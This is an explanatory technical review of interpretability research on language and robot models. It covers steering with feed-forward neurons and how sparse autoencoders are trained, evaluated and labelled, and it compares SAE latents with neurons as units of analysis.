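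For each task, they generated 100 prompts with ten solved examples each and 100 with none. They measured how each neuron's average activation differed between the two sets, then used gradients to estimate how much adding that difference would raise the score of the correct answer. These estimates gave them a starting group of neurons. An optimizer then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and how strongly.

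Setting the activations of 1 to 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those considered, was typically enough to make a model do the task without examples in the prompt. This worked better than function vectors, which shift whole activation vectors, and often as well as giving the model ten examples. For small groups of neurons, spreading them over several layers clearly worked better than using a single layer.

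Ernst and colleagues also found problems with simpler ways of choosing neurons and strengths. In an English-to-French task, some of the 16 neurons that the first estimate ranked highest lowered the correct answer's score. The score didn't rise linearly with strength, and when they changed two neurons together, the best strength was different for each.

These findings may not carry over exactly to feed-forward neurons. But they suggest that giving every neuron in a group the same α leaves a lot of room for improvement, and that some neurons with the right label may steer the model away from the desired behaviour. Finding those neurons would take examples of that behaviour, or at least test runs.

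### Mixed groups and drifting labels

Activating a group of neurons combines everything they promote, including unintended meanings. Häon and colleagues found the six neurons in their "slow" group by searching for both "slow" and "safe". Three of them mainly promote words such as "safe" and "safety", with no form of "slow" among their top ten tokens. The "fast" group includes two neurons for "risk". It is therefore unclear whether "slow", "safe" or the combination slowed the arm, and the "risk" neurons may have weakened the effect of the "fast" group. Testing the two parts of each group separately would have helped to answer this.

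A nearest-neighbour search can also group opposites together, because words like "up" and "down" appear in similar contexts and models often represent them by similar vectors. One neuron in the "up" group that Häon and colleagues found this way has "Down" among its top five tokens, and another has "left". Removing such neurons by hand seems sensible, but cleaner token lists don't guarantee an effect. The "high" group on the UR5 had cleaner lists than the "low" group, yet only "low" visibly changed the robot's movement.

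Babu and colleagues searched for neurons matching any of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", then removed by hand those whose top tokens were unrelated or conflicting. They kept ten as a general "motion" group. If their fixed-α tests used this whole group, some neurons may still have pushed the arm up while others pushed it down, which might help explain why the arm's mean height hardly changed.

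Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, steer models that navigate by choosing among "forward", "left", "right" and "stop". When a concept has an opposite, they give its neurons a positive activation and the opposite's neurons a negative one at the same time. They report that concept-level steering is possible in these models. The two groups must be clearly separate, since a neuron that promotes both "left" and "right" doesn't belong in either. A negative activation also promotes the tokens at the bottom of a neuron's token list, which may not match the desired concept.

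A more drastic option is to train a model whose individual neurons represent concepts sparsely, much as the entries of an SAE are meant to. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes such models. Adding a constant to one neuron's activation at every token position made such a model write much more about work, and doing the same to another neuron made it write much more about energy. The evidence consists of examples for hand-picked neurons, and the approach doesn't help with steering an existing model.

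A group of neurons that steers well in one model or task may not in another, because a value vector's meaning can change between them. Häon and colleagues don't know how fine-tuning affects steering. Babu and colleagues used a separately fine-tuned version of OpenVLA for each suite, and their results give some reason for concern. At α = 10, steering for speed raised the arm's mean speed from 14.2 to 15.2 cm/s in one suite but lowered it from 14.0 to 13.2 in another. These changes are small and may partly be noise. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an old group and an old α still work after fine-tuning. Rereading the token lists takes little effort, but someone has to run the robot again to see whether the neurons still move it in the same way.

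## Training a sparse autoencoder and naming its features

Value vectors are already part of the model, but researchers must train an SAE to get its directions. They choose a layer, run text through the frozen model, and record the layer's activations. They then train the SAE to reconstruct those activations, check how accurately it does so, and only then identify what its latents represent.

### Recording the activations

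A sparse autoencoder can be trained on activations from several sites within a layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the 512 feed-forward neurons in a one-layer transformer. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, each at three depths of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

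An SAE can only find concepts that the model represents at the layer it is trained on. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and one five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it mainly prepares the next-token prediction.

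The text can be ordinary web pages. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, ran OpenWebText through GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in sequences of up to 128 tokens. Some researchers also rescale the vectors. Gao and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 so that a few very long ones couldn't dominate training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z with one number per latent, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

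z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one latent's encoder direction. Its dot product with x, plus a bias, measures how strongly the latent responds. The function σ then sets most of these values to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is ReLU, which sets only the negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a latent's decoder direction, and x̂ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a bias.

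GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in its residual stream, and Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on it.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by λ. The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary can reconstruct its input without learning meaningful features. For example, an SAE with twice as many latents as input dimensions could copy every vector perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for positive values and one for negative values.

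This loss depends only on the recorded vector, its reconstruction and the latents' activations. It doesn't use tokens, the output matrix or concept labels. An SAE could therefore find a direction for approaching a cup from its handle side, if the model has one, even though no token expresses it. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training also ignored the features' effects on the model's output, so they could later use those effects to check the features independently.

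SAEs also work on models that don't process text. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on 256-dimensional vectors from a model that works with molecules. *VFUSE* (2026) illustrates its latents with proteins, including a viper neurotoxin.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses superposition to argue that such training can be expected to find concepts. If few features are present at a time, as superposition requires, each activation vector should be a sum of a few feature directions. A dictionary that rebuilds every vector from a few entries may well contain those directions, but this is not guaranteed, since other dictionaries may achieve an equally low loss.

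### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows what an SAE can recover that single neurons can't. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which are 120 degrees apart. The neurons can have negative activations. The encoder and decoder both use these three directions, with no biases, and σ is ReLU. Each feature has size 1 when present.

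| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Encoder before ReLU | Encoder after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.866) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only the second feature is present, neuron 1 has the value −0.5, the same as when only the third is present, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them. The encoder distinguishes them by using both neurons. It computes 1 for the second latent and −0.5 for the other two, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector exactly.

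When the first two features are present together, the encoder identifies both but reads each at half its true size. Their dot product is −0.5, so each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. This interference has the opposite sign from that between the pentagon's neighbouring features, which raise each other's readings. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this pair, but a feature present alone would then read 2. When all three features are present, their vectors cancel, so the encoder can't detect any of them.

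*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same arrangement with features of different sizes. If the three features have sizes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3 for the first and zero for the others, so it misses two real features. The paper proves, for a simplified SAE whose decoder is its encoder transposed, that full recovery generally requires extremely sparse features. Real SAEs have biases and separate encoder weights, which may help, but they still have to separate overlapping features.

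This causes trouble more often when features occur together more often. If each of the three features is present independently 5% of the time, only about 5% of the vectors that contain at least one feature contain more than one. That share rises to 57% if each feature is present half the time.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 term penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, which makes reconstructions too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Suppose a single feature has size 1 and its latent has the right direction. If the latent's activation is z and the penalty's coefficient is λ, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation settles at 0.9 and the reconstruction is 10% too small.

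The autoencoder can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction, which halves that latent's penalty. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every decoder direction at length 1.

Newer SAEs mostly replace the penalty with a rule about which latents may be active. The simplest is TopK, which Gao and colleagues used. It keeps the k largest latent values for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. This removes the shrinkage caused by the penalty and lets the trainer set the number of active latents directly. But TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

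BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest numbers across a batch of n vectors, so one vector can use more latents than another as long as the average is k. Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, was among the tokens that used few.

Under BatchTopK, a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They average the smallest positive activation from each of several batches and set any activation below that average to zero. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *VFUSE* both use BatchTopK in training and a threshold afterwards.

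JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold from the start. Suppose a latent's input is 0.9 when its feature is present and 0.2 when interference produces a false reading. ReLU keeps both values. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false reading but reduces the real one to 0.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 sets the false reading to 0 and leaves the real one at 0.9.

The thresholds are hard to learn. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize the number of active latents, which changes only when a reading crosses its threshold. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a single vector unchanged, so ordinary gradient training can't adjust the threshold. The average loss over many vectors does change smoothly, and they estimate its slope from the readings that fall within a narrow window around each threshold.

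The performance differences are fairly small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at a given number of active latents, JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both of their models and had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, though, JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less, except at k = 16, the lowest value they tried. BatchTopK's practical advantage is that k directly sets the average number of active latents, whereas JumpReLU requires several training runs to find the penalty that gives the desired average.

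### Checking the reconstruction

Two numbers describe a trained SAE, and it takes both to judge it. One is L0, the average number of latents active per token. The other is explained variance (EV), which compares the reconstruction error on held-out activations with the error from always guessing their mean:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

An EV of 80% means that the SAE's squared error is a fifth of what the guess would produce. EV usually rises with L0, so an EV is hard to interpret without the L0. An SAE can also score well on both without being informative. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector with one active latent per token, by having an entry for each possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from it.

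They also found signs of a limit to reconstruction: the formula they fitted to their GPT-4 results needed a term for error that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, the fitted value is about 20% of the variance. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that adding latents can't eliminate the error. Some of what remains may be noise, or structure that isn't a sum of a few directions.

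EV also weights errors only by their size, although a small error may greatly affect what the model does. A more direct check replaces the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs and measures how much worse it predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% is the harm from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no harm. However, zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. With the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

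None of these checks shows whether a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide training but didn't find a satisfactory one.

### Naming latents from the text that activates them

The latents in a newly trained SAE are identified only by number. Researchers usually name them as they would neurons, by asking a language model what the passages that most strongly activate each one have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the selection often includes some passages with weaker activations. These can help because a latent's strongest examples may all belong to one narrow case.

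The description then needs to be tested on text the language model didn't use to write it. Cui and colleagues give the description to another language model, which predicts whether new samples activate the latent, and they score the description by the share of correct predictions. Their ordinary TopK SAEs, trained on each of the 12 layers of the small language model Pythia-160M, scored between 71.6% and 79.5%. How good these scores are depends on the samples. If half of them activate the latent, random guesses would score 50%.

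A bad description can also score well if the test uses the wrong samples. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every real case, but it also predicts activation in many sentences where the feature is inactive. Negative examples drawn from random text would rarely include the word, so exposing the error takes sentences such as "the bus stop". Gao and colleagues expect this problem to grow with larger dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific.

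### Naming latents from the tokens they promote

Features can also be named without any text by projecting their decoder directions onto the vocabulary, as is done with value vectors. If the SAE is trained on neuron activations rather than the residual stream, its decoder directions must first be multiplied by the feed-forward block's second matrix.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on projected tokens with descriptions based on activating text, using residual-stream latents from Gemma-2-2B. In their steering test, a judge model read a latent's description and tried to identify which of three sets of texts was generated with that latent amplified. It chose correctly 56.5% of the time with projected-token descriptions and 49.2% with activating-text descriptions, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Descriptions based on the tokens whose scores changed most when the latent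 was amplified reached 54.9%, too close to the projected-token result to show which method is better.

Descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting what triggers a latent than those that combined both kinds of token evidence, which passed 53.1% of the time, 3.5 percentage points less. These pass rates are lower than the neuron results, but the test is harder for latents. A latent that stays at zero on all ten test sentences counts as a failure, so an irrelevant description would probably pass much less than half the time.

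The best approach was to give the language model both activating passages and projected tokens, which produced descriptions that passed the trigger test 66.9% of the time. The two sources often contain different information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read pairs of descriptions for 100 latents, all of which had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% the tokens suggested a broader concept than the text did, in another 23% the two descriptions complemented each other, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One latent activated on political events and milestones but promoted words for days, weeks and months, so either description alone would give a poor idea of it.

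Naming latents from tokens also brings back the dependence on vocabulary that training avoided, so researchers would have to name a latent for a particular grasp from the camera images that activate it instead.

### Dead latents

Many latents may end up doing nothing. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, and in their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. They also cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Under TopK, a latent that never makes the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. A dictionary with many dead latents has far fewer working latents than its nominal size, and its reconstructions are worse.

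One remedy is resampling. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that hadn't fired for many steps and pointed those latents' encoder directions at activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* uses a gentler version that resamples every 10 passes through the data and replaces at most 2% of latents each time.

Gao and colleagues instead initialized each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions, and added a second term to the loss. This term trains the most responsive dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. In the SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead, though that is still more than a million.

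A latent that looks dead may activate on text that hasn't been tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents from Gemma-2-2B that a public database listed as dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens these latents promote. Of the residual-stream latents, 62% activated, compared with 9.1% of the feed-forward latents. Most of those that activated needed only the start marker and one other token. An isolated token is an unusual input, so activating on one doesn't prove that a latent represents something useful, but it does show that the count of dead latents depends on the text used to check them.

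### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary adds new concepts and may also divide old ones, so that a latent for mathematics in a small SAE becomes separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Researchers call this division feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a case in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent activated on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L".

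Researchers can use labelled examples to detect when a concept has been split across several latents. For example, a simple classifier uses one latent, then two, to predict whether a token starts with "L". If adding the second latent sharply improves the prediction, the two probably share the concept. Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, and the finer latents may be more useful, but someone who finds only one of them has found only part of the concept.

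Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" activated instead, and its decoder direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was only about a fifth as strong as in the main latent, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

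To check that the model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction, researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had much effect.

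The sparsity penalty causes this. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "S", so a dictionary with separate latents for the word and its first letter must activate both. If the two feature directions are at right angles and each feature has size 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single latent.

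Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the second feature into the first one's latent. Interference can't explain the result because the features' directions were at right angles to each other.

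They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. EV can't reveal absorption, since the reconstruction may be perfect. A latent's top examples can't reveal it either, because they show where the latent activates and not where it should have. Finding it requires testing the latent on labelled cases of the whole concept. This makes absorption especially worrying for monitoring, where a latent for dangerous speed might fail to activate in a situation that has its own latent. In steering, amplifying the "short" latent would also push the model towards "starts with S".

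### Too few or too many active latents

A lower L0 gives simpler explanations and a higher one gives better reconstructions, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that a wrong one gives wrong features. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and if it is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix them.

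The two-neuron example shows how the first of these happens. Suppose the first two features often occur together, and TopK allows only one active latent. With the three correct directions, the SAE can best approximate the pair by activating one latent at 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. A fourth latent with the direction (0.5, 0.866) reconstructs the pair perfectly. Training will therefore favour this latent, even though it represents no single feature, and steering with it will change both concepts at once.

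Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure for finding the right L0. It gives the correct value in toy models, where they know the true features. In language models, whose true features are unknown, its value matches the L0 at which small sets of latents best predict labelled concepts. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

In the earlier first-letter experiments, the "starts with" latents at low L0 were usually right when they activated but missed many cases. At high L0 they caught more cases but gave more false alarms. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against assuming these values are best in general, because the results also varied by letter. Someone interested in a particular concept would do better to train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare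 them on labelled examples of that concept.

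## Whether SAE features are better units than neurons

A model already has neurons, but training an SAE takes data and compute. That training is worthwhile only if the SAE's latents are better units than neurons for understanding the model or changing what it does. Early evidence strongly favoured latents. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether latents are better, but they tested different things on different parts of the model.

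### A blind comparison in a small model

Much of the early case for SAEs comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer. One of the researchers then scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which.

Evaluations that use only a unit's strongest activations tend to make neurons look more interpretable than they are, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until someone checks their weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The annotator formed an interpretation of the unit, then awarded up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific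 it was. The sample covered 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant the annotator couldn't think of any interpretation for the typical neuron.

Automated tests also favored latents over neurons, but less strongly. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the unit would promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. To do well on this test, a unit must promote tokens related to the text that activates it, which steering doesn't require.

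A more serious problem for neurons is that some latents had no matching neuron. One latent responded to Hebrew text and promoted Hebrew characters. Its activations had a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the most similar neuron, and the researchers found no neuron with Hebrew among its top examples. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his replication with their own results. He checked how many neurons each latent's decoder direction involved. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the latents, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4%, and the other 92% were spread over many neurons.

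An SAE might also find patterns that exist in the text but not in the model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of this SAE's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

They also explained why neurons may be polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model can predict that token with certainty, but in the other three it must split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss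 falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the model is small. Its feed-forward block has only 512 neurons, so each may represent many more features than a neuron in a large model does. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, about 11%, because they never or almost never activated or had other unusual properties. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstructions removed 21% of the improvement in prediction that the block provides. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with a weaker sparsity penalty reduced this loss to 5.5%, while using the original neuron activations causes no loss.

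### How well latents separate concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs with the original activations of two much larger models, Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used public JumpReLU SAEs for each model. Their five datasets label words by part of speech or type of name, and texts by news topic, emotion or encyclopedia category.

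They measured how differently a unit behaves on different concepts. For k concepts, let f_i be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept i, let M be the average of these distributions, and let H be entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_i)] / log₂ k )

A score of 0 means the unit's activations look the same for every concept, and 1 means they don't overlap between concepts. For example, if there are two concepts and a unit's activation is either high or low, a unit that is high on 75% of one concept's examples and 25% of the other's scores 0.43. At 90% and 10%, it scores 0.73.

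The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-2B.

| Units | Active latents (L0) | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | Encyclopedia | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16k latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16k latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65k latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
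| SAE, 65k latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE separated the concepts better than the original activations, and the sparser SAE did better at each dictionary size. Sparsity seems to matter about as much as size, since the larger SAE with 197 active latents scored lower than the smaller one with 116 on three of the five datasets. On DeepSeek-R1, the scores rose from 0.29–0.44 to 0.60–0.72.

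Some of this advantage may come from the measure. Fereidouni and colleagues score a unit 1 if all its activations belong to one concept. A latent that activates on only one example would score 1 whatever it represents, and sparser SAEs probably have more such latents.

Their second experiment is less prone to this problem because it leaves out latents that activate on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples. In it, they tried to make the model fail on one concept while still recognizing the others. Their method, APP, estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. If the probability is 80%, APP keeps 20% of the activation.

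On news topics, APP lowered Gemma's accuracy on the target topic by 36 percentage points when applied to the original activations, and by 62 points with the sparser 65k SAE. Accuracy on the other topics fell by about 1 and 2 points, respectively. So the SAE made the removal much more effective, with similar side effects on other topics. Across Gemma's four SAEs, the five datasets and two measures of selectivity, APP did better with an SAE than without one in 38 of 40 comparisons.

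SAEs had no such advantage under crude interventions. When Fereidouni and colleagues set the most relevant units to zero, SAEs did better in only 19 of the same 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, zeroing units in the sparser 65k SAE lowered accuracy by 68 points on both the target and everything else. Better separation therefore helps only if the intervention uses it, and APP needs thousands of labelled examples to estimate its probabilities.

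Better separation doesn't always mean better control either. With APP on Gemma, the less sparse SAE of each size always had the lower separability score, but in 7 of 10 comparisons it gave a larger gap between the drop in accuracy on the target concept and the drop on other concepts. However, it usually did more damage to the model's general text prediction. On DeepSeek-R1, this damage was worse with the SAE than with the original activations for all five intervention methods on all five datasets. With APP on parts of speech, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 7.1 with the SAE and 0.27 without it.

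Another problem with using these results against neurons is that Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward block. A feed-forward block applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, so training is more likely to align features with those units. The residual stream has no such function, so there is much less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

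### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested feed-forward neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They wanted to find circuits, small sets of units that account for how a model performs a task. Researchers often build circuits from SAE latents because they assume a circuit of neurons would be too large.

Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs a sentence opening such as "The parents" with "The parent", and the model should prefer "are" after the first and "is" after the second. Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

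If a circuit is good, the model should still assign a higher probability to the right verb than to the wrong one when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average activation. That difference should disappear when the units inside the circuit are set to their averages instead.

They chose the units with an attribution method called RelP, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by how strongly that activation affects the preference for the right verb. If a neuron's activation is 2 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the preference for "are", the neuron scores (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. RelP estimates the activation's effect on the preference with a single backward pass through a simplified model, in which the non-linear parts are fixed at their values for that sentence. It also halves the gradient through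 each gated block, because the input affects both factors of a neuron's activation there and would otherwise count twice.

About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, were enough to pass both checks almost perfectly. (A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.) Passing with SAE latents took a similar number. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope collection and covered the feed-forward outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. In further tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons came close to the public Gemma Scope SAEs.

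Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier findings to two choices. First, they used the neurons' activations before the feed-forward block multiplies them by its second matrix, while earlier comparisons used the block's output, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because each value vector has thousands of entries, which spread a single neuron's effect over thousands of output coordinates. Second, they used RelP. With an older method, Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents.

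A second task tested whether people could also understand and steer such circuits. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

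### Why both results can hold

A unit can separate concepts poorly in general and still explain a particular computation well. For example, a neuron might respond to both Korean text and plural subjects. Its activation would be ambiguous on varied text, so it would score poorly on separability. But in a subject-verb agreement task, prompts like "The secretaries near the cars" contain no Korean, so the neuron reliably indicates a plural subject. It could be an important part of a small circuit, and changing its activation could change the verb the model predicts, though the same change might have odd effects on a Korean prompt.

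Both studies found weaknesses in units other than feed-forward neurons. Fereidouni and colleagues found that residual-stream coordinates separate concepts poorly, and Arora and colleagues found that coordinates of the feed-forward output make large circuits. Neither result is much evidence against feed-forward neurons.

However, a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description refers to "words indicating qualities or categories". In the Dallas example, the 23 neurons with clear roles are only 9% of those with high scores.

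The result also doesn't show that neurons' top tokens make good labels. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their causal effect on particular prompts and interpreted them mostly with descriptions based on the text that activates them. They didn't use vocabulary projection, which can miss how later layers use a neuron's output. Their results therefore support the claim that a few neurons can control a behavior, but not that a keyword search like the one Häon and colleagues used on robot models will find the right ones. Arora and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's natural activation by a factor, which preserves its response to context, whereas Häon and colleagues replaced the activation with a constant.

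### What each side can answer

A proponent of SAEs can reply that Arora and colleagues made the task easy for neurons. Templates hide a neuron's other meanings, and the researchers already knew which behavior they wanted to explain. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter, or when a unit has to work on varied inputs. The Hebrew latent is a good example, because no search through single neurons would have found it. This seems right, but evidence from a model with 512 neurons can't show how many important concepts lack their own neuron in a model with hundreds of thousands.

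Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons before turning to SAEs. Neurons reproduce the model's computation exactly, whereas an SAE leaves an error that may affect the output. In their own comparison, they allowed SAE circuits to include this error. SAE latents also suffer from splitting and absorption, and using them throughout a model's training takes extra computation. Arora and colleagues further argue that newer architectures favour sparse activations, partly because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. The one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues weakens this last argument, since a neuron that rarely fires can still have two meanings.

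Other work from October 2026 gives some support for using neurons as units, though much of it concerns transcoders. These are dictionaries that learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, rather than to reconstruct activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both what activates them and what they write. In such cases, training has mostly rediscovered a unit the model already had. Going by Nanda's figure of 4%, such matches seem much rarer for SAE latents, but that figure comes from a single one-layer model.

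*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model in which neurons are the right units by design. Each feed-forward output is a sum of a few known value vectors, so a perfect dictionary would recover those vectors. A transcoder's average similarity to the vectors was 52.6% higher than that of an SAE trained on the outputs. Ordinary models aren't built this way, but the result shows that an SAE can replace good units with worse ones.

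A fairer test would apply the separability score to feed-forward neurons and to an SAE trained on those neurons' activations, then steer with both on varied prompts. If the neurons still scored far lower, finding a small neuron circuit for a narrow task would be a weak reason not to use an SAE.

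## How much data a sparse autoencoder needs

Researchers usually give an SAE's training budget as a single token count. For example, in *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on one billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They split the tokens into 31,250 batches of 32,000, so training used each activation once.

In that case, the number of unique activation vectors equals the total number the optimizer processes, but the two can differ. Going through 100 million recorded activations ten times also gives the SAE a billion training presentations, with only 100 million unique activations. The number of unique activations determines how much text or robot footage someone has to find, run through the model and perhaps store, while the number of presentations determines how long the SAE trains.

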